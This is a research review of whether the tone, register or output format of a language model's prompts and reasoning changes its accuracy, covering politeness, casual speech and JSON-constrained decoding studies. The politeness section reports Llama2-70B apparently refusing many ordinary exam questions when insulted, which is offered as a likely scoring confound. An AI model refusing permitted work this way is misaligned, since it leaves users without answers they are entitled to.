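# Does the register or formality of a language model's output change how well it reasons?

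## How style could affect reasoning, and how to test it

Register is the variety of language people choose for a situation: formal in a court filing, casual in a text message, telegraphic in a lab notebook, technical among specialists. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work through a physics problem in full academic sentences, clipped fragments or casual conversation, and both prompts and training influence which they use. Researchers have tested whether the choice changes how often a model reaches the right answer. A change of style usually changes other things too, especially the length of the text, and most of the work is in separating the effects of those changes from the effect of style.

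### Tokens, reasoning traces and final answers

A language model works on tokens, units of text that range from single characters to whole words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building tokens, with the string "abcababc". The procedure replaces the most frequent neighbouring pair, "ab", with a new symbol, d, which shortens the string to "dcddc". It then replaces "dc", now the most common pair, with e, which leaves "ede". On a large body of English, the same merging gives most common words their own token, while rarer words take several. A slangy or misspelled phrase can therefore use more tokens than its standard equivalent, even when it has fewer characters.

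The model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this with the chain rule of probability:

$$\Pr(x_0,\dots,x_m)=\Pr(x_0)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and whatever it has already written, so a casual first sentence is input to the next sentence, just as the user's question is. A single token can change the answer. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a model is asked who the current British head of state is, and its answer depends on whether it first writes that the year is 2021 or 2024. The paper's hypothesis was that most of the tokens a model is likely to pick would change only surface features, not the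 outcome. It is an open question whether this holds for tokens that change the style, though they seem like obvious candidates.

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving the user a final answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe how developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and rewarded it for both accuracy and following this format.

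A style can appear in the prompt, the reasoning trace or the final answer, and it can affect only the text that comes after it. The register of the final answer therefore cannot affect the trace, but an instruction to answer in a chatty way can, because it is already in the prompt when the model writes the trace. When a model writes no separate trace, its working is part of the answer, so the answer's register could affect the reasoning.

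### What counts as register

Register is distinct from format, persona, length and content, but changing it usually changes at least one of them too. Format is the layout or syntax of a text, such as a bulleted list or JSON (a notation of brackets and named fields that software can parse). A persona is a character or role that a prompt or training assigns to the model. Length is the number of tokens, and content is the facts, steps and checks that the text states. "3 boxes, 4 each, so 12" and "There are three boxes, each of which contains four items; the total is therefore twelve" have the same content in different registers, but the second is more than twice as long.

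The same overlap complicates measurement. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) scored the formality of model output by counting features such as Latinate vocabulary, long words, hedges ("perhaps", "might") and discourse markers ("however", "therefore"). Scores were highest for a school setting and lowest for a video blog. These features are a reasonable way to describe tone, but in a reasoning trace "however" may mark the point where the model abandons a bad approach, so an edit that removes the word to make the trace more casual may also remove the correction. *Thought Anchors* (2025) gives some reason for this concern. It resampled individual sentences of a trace and found that sentences used for planning or managing uncertainty affected what followed more than sentences used for computing or recalling facts.

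A difference in length can also be mistaken for an effect of register. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) took 110 documents and compared the sentences that only models picked with those that only human readers picked. The models' sentences had more definitional verbs and more capitalised words, so the models seemed to prefer an encyclopedic register. But their sentences were also 20.5 characters longer on average, and a longer sentence has more chances to contain a capital or a comma. After controlling for length and position in the document, the paper dropped the register explanation, although two features remained nominally significant.

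### Three routes from style to accuracy

Style could affect reasoning if models associate it with the quality of the text they were trained on. Careful proofs and careless forum posts are written differently, so a trace that opens like a forum post might make forum-post mistakes more probable. If so, the loss of accuracy should depend on what the training data contained, and further training on good solutions in the same style should remove it. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) found that accuracy varied with the required format, and that a little fine-tuning on formatted examples shrank the differences. The paper attributed the bias to uneven exposure to formats in training. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the fine-tuning may have only taught the models to follow format instructions.

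Style could also change how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A terse register leaves fewer tokens for intermediate results, and a chatty one adds padding. The direction of the effect is hard to predict because more reasoning isn't always better. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did best within a certain range of reasoning lengths for each problem, and that its accuracy fell substantially when it reasoned for longer.

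Alternatively, the style request could act as an extra instruction that competes with the problem. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that this happens with JSON because the model has to track brackets, quotation marks and field order through the same token-by-token process it uses to do the mathematics. If style requests compete in this way, accuracy should fall most on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the drop should mostly disappear if the model solves the problem first and restyles the solution afterwards. A drop in accuracy alone fits all three accounts, so only these further predictions can distinguish them.

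### Defining the causal effect

The quantity of interest is a difference between two interventions:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{style A})) - P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{style B}))$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the experimenter sets the style, rather than collecting traces and sorting them by style. This matters because if a model tends to write casually on easy problems and formally on hard ones, casual traces will reach correct answers more often even if style has no effect. Assigning both styles to the same problems removes the link between style and difficulty.

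Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, applied this definition to output formats on eight reasoning tasks and reported no causal effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance thresholds. One of the findings of no effect covers a rise from 25% to 33% on a test of IT operations (p = 0.179). That result leaves open whether format affects the score, so the data don't justify calling the two independent.

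The formula above gives the total effect, which includes everything the style brings about, extra or missing working included. For someone choosing a prompt this may be all that matters. For someone asking whether register itself affects reasoning, the relevant quantity holds length *L* and content *C* at chosen values *l* and *c*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{A}, L{=}l, C{=}c)) - P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{B}, L{=}l, C{=}c))$$

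In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) had a larger model rewrite 10,000 modern Chinese reasoning traces in wenyan (Classical Chinese, a very compact literary register), then trained a small reasoning model on the result. They trained a second copy on compact modern-Chinese rewrites of the same traces, and a third on long modern-Chinese ones. When output was cut off at 1,024 tokens, the wenyan model answered 52.9% of 588 exam questions correctly and the long-form model 37.1%, a total effect of nearly 16 points. The compact modern-Chinese model scored 52.2%, so the wenyan model's advantage over it was 0.7 points, or about four questions. With a 6,144-token limit, that advantage was 2.2 points, or about thirteen questions. Most of the gain at the tighter limit therefore came from brevity. The remaining advantage can't be attributed purely to register, because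 the compact modern traces were somewhat shorter than the wenyan ones.

A simpler test, which lets a model write freely and then compares formal and casual traces of equal length, would be biased because a problem's difficulty also affects trace length. If a model is naturally brief when casual, a long casual trace probably belongs to a hard problem, while a formal trace of the same length may belong to an easy one. Matching on length afterwards therefore brings back the bias that the intervention removed.

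Content is harder to hold constant than length. In *TEMPER*, a study of prompt tone, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote problems in emotional language and checked that every number and quantity was preserved. They also tested unemotional paraphrases to see whether rewording alone reduced accuracy. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) formally separates the effects of wording and meaning by comparing outcomes when only a question's wording changes with outcomes when its meaning changes too. Reasoning traces are harder to check, because a rewrite can drop a sanity check and still keep every number. These tests all concern accuracy, and separate ones are needed for faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer.

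### Other explanations for a difference

The simplest way style can affect a model's score is through truncation. If a model reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning, it gives no answer and the grader marks it wrong. In Li and Zhou's experiment, the original model, which reasoned in ordinary modern Chinese, left 87.5% of questions unanswered at a limit of 1,024 tokens and scored 11.4%. With 6,144 tokens, it scored 58.8% and beat every retrained version. Testing only at the smaller limit would have made ordinary modern Chinese seem much worse for reasoning than it was.

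Grading software can mark a correct answer wrong. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked models to return Python programs inside JSON, where line breaks often arrive with a doubled escape character. If the software that extracts the program does not repair this, pass rates fall to nearly zero even when the code is correct. Researchers also differ in how they treat replies they cannot score. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, counted such replies as incorrect in its significance tests. The rule is defensible, but it means that a measured drop in scores can include parsing failures as well as reasoning failures.

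Style prompts tend to carry extra information. In Fan's study, the plain prompt was 82 characters long and the JSON prompt was 1,774, because the JSON prompt also told the model to restate the problem, list known values and verify each step. Those instructions could help or hurt reasoning even without the JSON format. An information-matched control deals with this by asking for the same content without the format, and Fan ran one in prose. Jadhav and colleagues tracked prompt length and acknowledged that it remained a confound in their design.

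Results also vary between runs, even when the temperature, the parameter that controls random choice among tokens, is set to zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that rounding errors in computer arithmetic depend on the hardware, the software and even which other requests share the batch. They cite accuracy deviations of up to 9% for reasoning models from such causes. Fan found a 5-point advantage for JSON in one run of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a 0.6-point deficit when averaging over three runs. A JSON condition that had scored 93% scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated it later. Fan blames drift in the provider's servers, which may well be right, but the swing is as large as the format effects under study. Running the old style twice is an easy precaution that shows how many answers change when the style stays the same.

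The last problem is that an instruction such as "be casual" can be worded in hundreds of ways, and testing one wording shows only the effect of that wording. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues pooled their tests over several system prompts. Style can also interact with other parts of the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, Jadhav and colleagues found that combining JSON, an expert persona and moderately urgent language lowered the score by 12.2 points more than the sum of their separate effects predicted.

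### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 problems in its old style and the same 100 in a new one, with these results:

| | Right in new style | Wrong in new style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in old style | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong in old style | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy has fallen by 8 points. The standard test for such paired data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, ignores the 84 problems whose result stayed the same. They say something about how hard the problems are and nothing about which style is better. If style makes no difference, each of the remaining 16 is as likely to flip one way as the other, like a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of four or fewer heads in sixteen tosses:

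$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2\times 2517}{65536}\approx 0.077$$

If the two styles were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one in thirteen comparisons (p ≈ 0.077), which is slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, showed that the exact test is too conservative and recommended a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split. The mid-p version gives 0.049 here, and McNemar's original approximation, $(12-4)^2/(12+4)=4$ on a chi-squared scale, gives 0.046. A researcher who chooses the formula after seeing the counts can therefore make the result significant or not.

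A rough 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points, or from negligible to severe. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of problems a paired comparison needs. By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point loss at this rate of flips requires about 190 problems. With 100, the chance is roughly one in two. Real studies use samples of about this size. When Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems, the model missed ten problems in JSON that it had otherwise solved and solved three that it had otherwise missed, for a p-value of 0.092.

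Testing more styles also makes a chance difference more likely. If a team tests five new styles that are exactly as good as the old one, each on a separate set of problems, it has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one result as extreme as 12 against 4. *A, B, C, or Stable?* made 36 comparisons on each benchmark and applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant.

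This arithmetic does not identify the cause. If three of the twelve problems were lost only because the reply ran out of tokens, the split without those cut-offs would be 9 against 4, and the exact p-value would rise to 0.27. Testing more problems would not fix this, because a larger sample with the same rate of cut-off replies would give a smaller p-value but still mix the effect of the token budget with the effect of style.

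## Tone and layout of the prompt

Experimenters can vary a prompt's style more easily than the style of a model's reasoning, because they write the prompt themselves. They can change its punctuation, politeness or fluency without changing the question, but they can only ask or train a model to reason in a particular style.

### A search over prompt formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt details that should make no difference, such as whether a colon follows the word "Passage", whether that word is in capitals, and whether options are labelled with letters or Roman numerals. They wrote a grammar that divides a prompt into fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Formats count as equivalent if they have the same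 structure and descriptors, even if their casing, separators and spacing differ. They kept the task wording and the choice of worked examples fixed.

Testing every format on a full dataset would cost too much, so their method, FormatSpread, treats the search as a bandit problem. A gambler facing many slot machines with a limited supply of coins has to learn which machine pays best without wasting coins on the others. Here each format is a machine, and each coin buys a test on a small batch of new questions. After format *i* has produced $S_i$ correct answers out of $N_i$, FormatSpread describes its unknown accuracy with a Beta distribution, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode the starting assumptions:

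$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

At each step, the search draws one random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw, and updates that format's counts. This is called Thompson sampling, and it tests promising formats most often while still sometimes testing uncertain ones. The search uses half its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst, and the spread is the difference in accuracy between them. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, the estimate came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with within 4 points when the tests were divided equally among the formats.

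Across 53 classification tasks and several models, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten random prompt formats was 7.5 points. The largest difference was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tested over 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. In one task with four possible labels, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so 4.3% looks more like a strong bias towards a wrong label than an inability to tell the labels apart.

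These figures describe the best and worst cases, and the gap between them can only grow as the search covers more formats. Two formats picked at random would usually differ by less. The results also don't support general advice about layout, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When Sclar and colleagues took three formats, each one small change from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily across the three about a third of the time, as it would if the formats were in random order.

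### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Prefix matching checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer. Probability ranking takes the valid option to which the model gives the highest probability, regardless of its written reply. Under prefix matching, 24% of single changes to a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under ranking, so the models appeared much more fragile under prefix matching.

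Ranking can mislead too, because the option with the highest probability at the first token may not be the one the model would give in a full reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under ranking, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under ranking and 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that range cannot have so small a standard deviation, so the range is probably 1.7.) On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the ordinary grading software already recognises equivalent expressions, scores varied little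 between templates under either grading method.

Both scores for Gemma-2 come from the same model and templates, so the difference between them must come from scoring. This doesn't show how much of the 2023 result was an artefact, because Hua and colleagues used twelve paraphrased templates instead of searching hundreds of formats for the worst one, and their models had more training in following varied instructions than LLaMA-2 did.

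Their human check also complicates the conclusion that templates barely affect correctness. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, they gave the same verdict under every template for only 52% of questions, and on MATH for 68%. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average, so this variation is less of a concern for comparing models than for asking one hard question once. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on a PhD-level benchmark. Opening with "Please" or "I order" changed the results on particular questions, but the differences disappeared in the total. Layout mattered more, with an unformatted version of the prompt lowering GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points (95% interval 4.0 to 13.6).

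### Politeness and rudeness

For *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The English test used 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Meta's Llama2-70B scored 55.1% with the politest prompt, 51.3% with the second rudest and 28.4% with the rudest, which called the model a scumbag.

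The sharp drop at the rudest level may have little to do with reasoning. In a separate test for stereotypes, the same model tended to refuse when the prompt was at its rudest. Refusing about 45% of the MMLU questions and answering the rest as well as it did at the second-rudest level would produce the 28.4% score. The version of Llama2-70B without chat training fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%, which also fits this explanation, since models learn to refuse during chat training. The published scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so this remains a guess.

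GPT-4 showed no such collapse. It scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest. Its lowest score, 73.9%, and its highest, 79.1%, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale. With 5,700 questions, that 5-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, but an effect of politeness itself would be unlikely to put the best and worst scores at adjacent levels. Each level had only one English prompt, so the specific wording of those two prompts is a more likely cause. The pattern was different again in Japanese, where GPT-3.5 did best at the second-rudest level.

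A year later, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported in *Mind Your Tone* that rudeness helped. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool write 50 questions and the answer key, then added prefixes in five tones. They ran each version ten times on GPT-4o, which had to reply with a single letter. Average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral and 84.8% for very rude ones.

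The gap of 4 points is two questions out of fifty. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing ten runs with ten others on the same questions, so they show that the gap repeats on those fifty questions, not that it would appear on others. McNemar's exact test, which treats each question as one observation, gives p = 0.5 for two questions gained and none lost. When the same researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 82.6% with very rude ones, and 80.4%, its lowest score, with neutral ones.

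Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, ran a better test of the same idea. They took 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects, borrowed one of the very rude prefixes ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?") and computed confidence intervals over questions, not runs. Of 54 comparisons between tones on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, four were significant, all in philosophy or law and none larger than 3.3 points. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level, and the researchers did not correct for this. The direction of the differences was more consistent, with the politer or neutral version scoring higher in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved the very rude prompt. An insult may well lower these models' scores by about a point, but the data don't support the idea that it helps.

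### Two follow-ups on the same four models

Dobariya and Kumar followed their fifty-question study with two larger experiments in 2026. In May, a longer paper also titled *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. In July, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used the same questions but told the models to show their reasoning step by step, and counted the tokens they wrote. Both experiments ran each condition ten times. Each cell below gives accuracy in May, accuracy in July and average output tokens in July.

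| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80.8 / 88.6 / 291 | 78.1 / 86.3 / 1,373 | 89.8 / 89.2 / 928 | 60.5 / 86.8 / 1,943 |
| Very polite | 81.0 / 88.5 / 286 | 80.3 / 86.3 / 1,379 | 90.0 / 88.5 / 895 | 72.6 / 86.5 / 1,979 |
| Polite | 81.0 / 88.7 / 277 | 81.1 / 86.2 / 1,366 | 89.9 / 89.0 / 939 | 73.0 / 87.7 / 2,195 |
| Neutral | 81.3 / 87.8 / 270 | 82.4 / 86.4 / 1,216 | 89.4 / 90.1 / 800 | 70.9 / 88.2 / 1,222 |
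| Rude | 81.0 / 89.0 / 223 | 79.8 / 86.8 / 1,199 | 90.3 / 87.6 / 725 | 72.5 / 85.3 / 1,652 |
| Very rude | 81.2 / 88.2 / 261 | 78.0 / 87.0 / 1,278 | 90.0 / 87.7 / 798 | 67.0 / 86.0 / 1,822 |
| Threatening | 79.3 / 88.7 / 261 | 71.2 / 86.9 / 1,234 | 90.7 / 88.6 / 942 | 64.2 / 87.0 / 1,605 |

No tone was best for every model, and no model had the same best tone in both months. GPT-4o scored highest with neutral prompts in May and lowest with them in July, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite.

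Some of the differences in May are too large to be noise. Flash Lite scored 10.4 points lower with sycophantic prompts than with neutral ones, and a paired test over questions, corrected for multiple comparisons, gave a p-value of about 3 in a billion. GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower with threats, a net loss of more than 60 correct answers. In July, though, Flash Lite scored only 1.4 points lower with sycophantic prompts, and GPT-5-nano scored half a point higher with threats than with neutral prompts.

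The July differences are mostly small. GPT-4o's averages for the seven tones span 1.2 points, while its ten runs with the neutral prompt span 2.3. Kumar and Dobariya's significance test still detects an effect of tone, because averaging ten runs removes much of the random variation, but like the fifty-question test it treats the questions as fixed. Flash Lite gave identical results in every run, so its ten runs give no more information than one. It got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one, and the totals imply that 8 changed in the opposite direction. McNemar's exact test gives p ≈ 0.005 for that pair. But neutral and rude were the best and worst of the seven tones, and multiplying by the 21 possible pairs raises p to about 0.10.

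Too much changed between May and July to identify one cause of the reversals. The July prompts had new wording. Kumar and Dobariya also switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning, which the May paper had conjectured threats might trigger. In July the models could also write out their working, which affected some models' scores far more than tone did. With neutral prompts, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points higher in July than in May, and Flash Lite scored 17 points higher.

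The token counts don't isolate the effect of tone, because the July prefixes, though about the same length, contain different instructions. The rude prefix includes instructions to answer immediately and not to "give any extra text", the polite one an instruction to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-4o wrote 23% fewer tokens for the rude prompt than for the sycophantic one, as expected from the instruction to be brief. The largest gap, 44% between Flash Lite's polite and neutral conditions, is also in the direction expected from the instructions. A fair test of tone would need a rude prompt with an instruction to be careful and a polite one with an instruction to be brief.

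### Typed and spoken questions

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, rewrote the question itself instead of adding a politeness prefix. They used a language model to turn written problems into transcripts of casual speech, with hesitations and false starts, and of formal speech, like a prepared talk. They then tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks and compared each rewritten problem with its original.

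Casual speech lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average and formal speech by 2.2. The largest loss was 20.3 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. Hu and colleagues rewrote only the task descriptions and left the code and examples intact. The five models lost an average of 6.2 points on HumanEval, so the other four averaged a loss of less than 3 points.

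Casual and formal transcripts differ in much more than register. The casual rewrites were 66% longer than the originals and contained about eight fillers each, such as "um" and "you know". They also ran sentences together: an average problem went from 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas to 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas. Hu and colleagues tried to separate these properties:

- Adding fillers to the written question, with no other change, cost 2.6 points.
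- Removing the fillers from the casual transcript recovered nothing, so they cannot be the only cause.
- Removing capital letters and punctuation from the written question cost about 2 points on arithmetic and nothing measurable on science questions. Dropping some articles and prepositions was nearly free.
- Moving the final question to the front of an arithmetic problem cost about 2 points.

The most harmful rewrite compressed the transcript into concise textbook prose, and accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K fell by 26 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to reordering, because this rewrite also moved the question. But moving the question by itself lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, so most of the drop must have another cause. In a check by a model, only 73% of the compressed versions preserved the meaning of the original question, compared with 89% of the casual ones.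 Lost content explains part of the drop, but accuracy still fell substantially on problems that passed the check.

An analysis of individual errors suggests that casual speech mostly leads the model to misread the problem. The researchers took 20 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in the written version but missed in the casual spoken version, and found no arithmetic slips. In 11 cases the model had dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing. For example, one problem states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and asks how many plays remain on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model computed (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. In the spoken version, the limit came in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to the two DVDs combined, computing 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. In another five cases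 the model lost track of the final question, and in three the rewrite had changed the problem's meaning.

These are failures to understand a badly organised question. A casual prompt can be fluent and well organised ("hey, quick one: each DVD lasts 1,000 plays…"), while the premises of a formal prompt can be hard to find among subordinate clauses. The study had no fluent casual condition, so it did not isolate the effect of informality. The error analysis also covers a different model and task from those with the 20.3-point loss. Hu and colleagues capped replies at 256 to 512 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and did not report whether longer casual prompts led to more truncated programs.

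With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B recovered almost completely from random typing errors on 164 GSM8K problems, but its loss from casual speech shrank only from 6.4 points to 5.5. That difference is one or two answers, so it is weak evidence about whether extra reasoning helps with casual speech.

### The style of the replies

A prompt's tone could affect accuracy by changing the register in which the model reasons, but these studies hardly test that. In the fifty-question study, the May follow-up and the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the model had to answer with one letter, which has almost no register. Hu and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct. Yin and colleagues measured the length of summaries and found that they became shorter as English prompts became less polite, then longer again for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B at the rudest level. In July, Kumar and Dobariya counted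 tokens, words and characters. They wrote that models adapt to the user's register, but they scored the tone of only their own prefixes.

Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, came closest to measuring reply style. They collected ratings for 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies, covering five levels of politeness and three languages. Each pair was rated on eight qualities, including clarity, depth, conciseness and readability. They found that the effects of politeness depended on the language and the model. They did not rate formality, and both formal and informal replies can be clear and concise.

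Prompt studies can show that a prompt's wording affects accuracy, and sometimes the reply's length, without showing that the reply's style contributed. To separate the effects of prompt wording and reply style, an experiment would have to vary them independently, by pairing both casual and formal prompts with requests for casual and formal reasoning, and then check whether the models complied. Requests for JSON or an expert persona raise the same problem because they also change both the prompt and the reply.

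The July study prints a few replies in full, and these suggest that register does not explain the difference in scores. One question asks for the shape of the thionyl chloride molecule. After the rude prompt, Flash Lite wrote 430 tokens, missed a pair of electrons on the sulphur atom and chose the wrong shape. After the neutral prompt, it made the same mistake but then rechecked the bonding, found the missing pair and corrected its answer, in 1,280 tokens. Both replies read like a chemistry textbook, but only the second included a check. However, Kumar and Dobariya took this example from the 25 questions that Flash Lite got right only after the neutral prompt, and did not discuss the 8 it got right only after the rude one. Over all 570 questions, Flash Lite wrote about a third more after the rude prompt than after the neutral one, so its lower score after the rude prompt cannot simply be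 the result of writing less.

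## Reasoning inside JSON, XML and other fixed formats

When a model's reply goes to another program, it usually has to be in a fixed format, most often JSON. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, enforce it as the model writes, or do both. Format is therefore easier to study than tone, because an experimenter can keep the prompt the same and change only whether the format is enforced.

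### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding forces a format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid reply, and a parser tracks how far the reply has got through those rules. If the model has written `{"answer": ` and the grammar requires a number there, the parser allows digits and a minus sign but no letters. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token from what is left. If $p$ is the model's own distribution and $V_i$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $i$, the masked distribution is

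$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in V_i]}{\sum_{t \in V_i} p(t \mid x_{<i})}$$

The reply always follows the grammar, provided the model finishes before its token limit. But the mask checks only whether a token could lead to a valid reply, not how likely the model was to continue that way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that writes five binary digits at random. The grammar accepts 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. The model gives them all the same probability, so each should come up one time in 17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore comes up half the time, and each of the other sixteen only one time in 32.

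Rejection sampling avoids this distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid replies, but it is slow when valid replies are rare. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid reply after that token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* discusses this chance under the name "expected future grammaticality". In the example it is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct odds of 1 to 16. Computing this chance is intractable for a real grammar, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from the parser's state. On average, by a standard measure of divergence, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and generation took at most 25% longer.

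Even an exact correction would not let the model reason before answering. Suppose a model would begin by reasoning 90% of the time, reply "Yes" and stop 6% of the time, and reply "No" and stop 4% of the time. A grammar that accepts only those two words raises "Yes" to 60% and "No" to 40%, which is exactly the model's own distribution over valid replies, so there is nothing to correct. But if the model had reasoned first, it might have answered "No" nearly every time.

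### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely*

The argument about whether formats damage reasoning started with *Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared free text with prompts that asked for JSON, XML or YAML, and with JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the restrictions got tighter. When GPT-3.5 had to join the last letters of several names in JSON mode, every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help.

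Tam and colleagues' results on grade-school maths suggest that the schema, the list of fields a reply must contain, mattered more than JSON itself. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in free text and 87.0% when told to reply in JSON with no schema, but 23.4% with a schema. Formatting errors probably caused much of that drop, since the paper reports a 60% parsing-error rate for the model's JSON replies on this benchmark. GPT-3.5 fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing errors, so its drop needs another explanation.

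The paper's conclusion that stricter formats do more harm also fits poorly with its test of GPT-4o-mini. The model scored higher on all three reasoning tasks with OpenAI's schema enforcement, the strictest option, than when the prompt simply asked for a format. JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024) on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-generation software and so has an interest in the outcome. He mainly objected that the prompts were not comparable. The free-text prompt for the letter task described the expected reply, while a JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt wrote a prompt with a schema and a worked example, and reran the tasks on Llama-3-8B. With constrained decoding, the model scored 78% on the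 maths problems (77% without), 77% on the letter task (73% without) and 44% on tracking shuffled objects (41% without).

The rerun is good evidence that bad prompts caused the largest losses, but weak evidence that structure helps, because the 4-point difference on the 150 letter problems amounts to six problems. The 73% on the letter task also comes from the same JSON prompt with constrained decoding switched off, so the comparison tests the effect of constrained decoding, not of asking for JSON. Kurt also showed how much the score depends on the method used to extract the answer. The same recorded free-text replies scored 35% with a strict pattern match, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible pattern match.

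### Separating the prompt from the decoder

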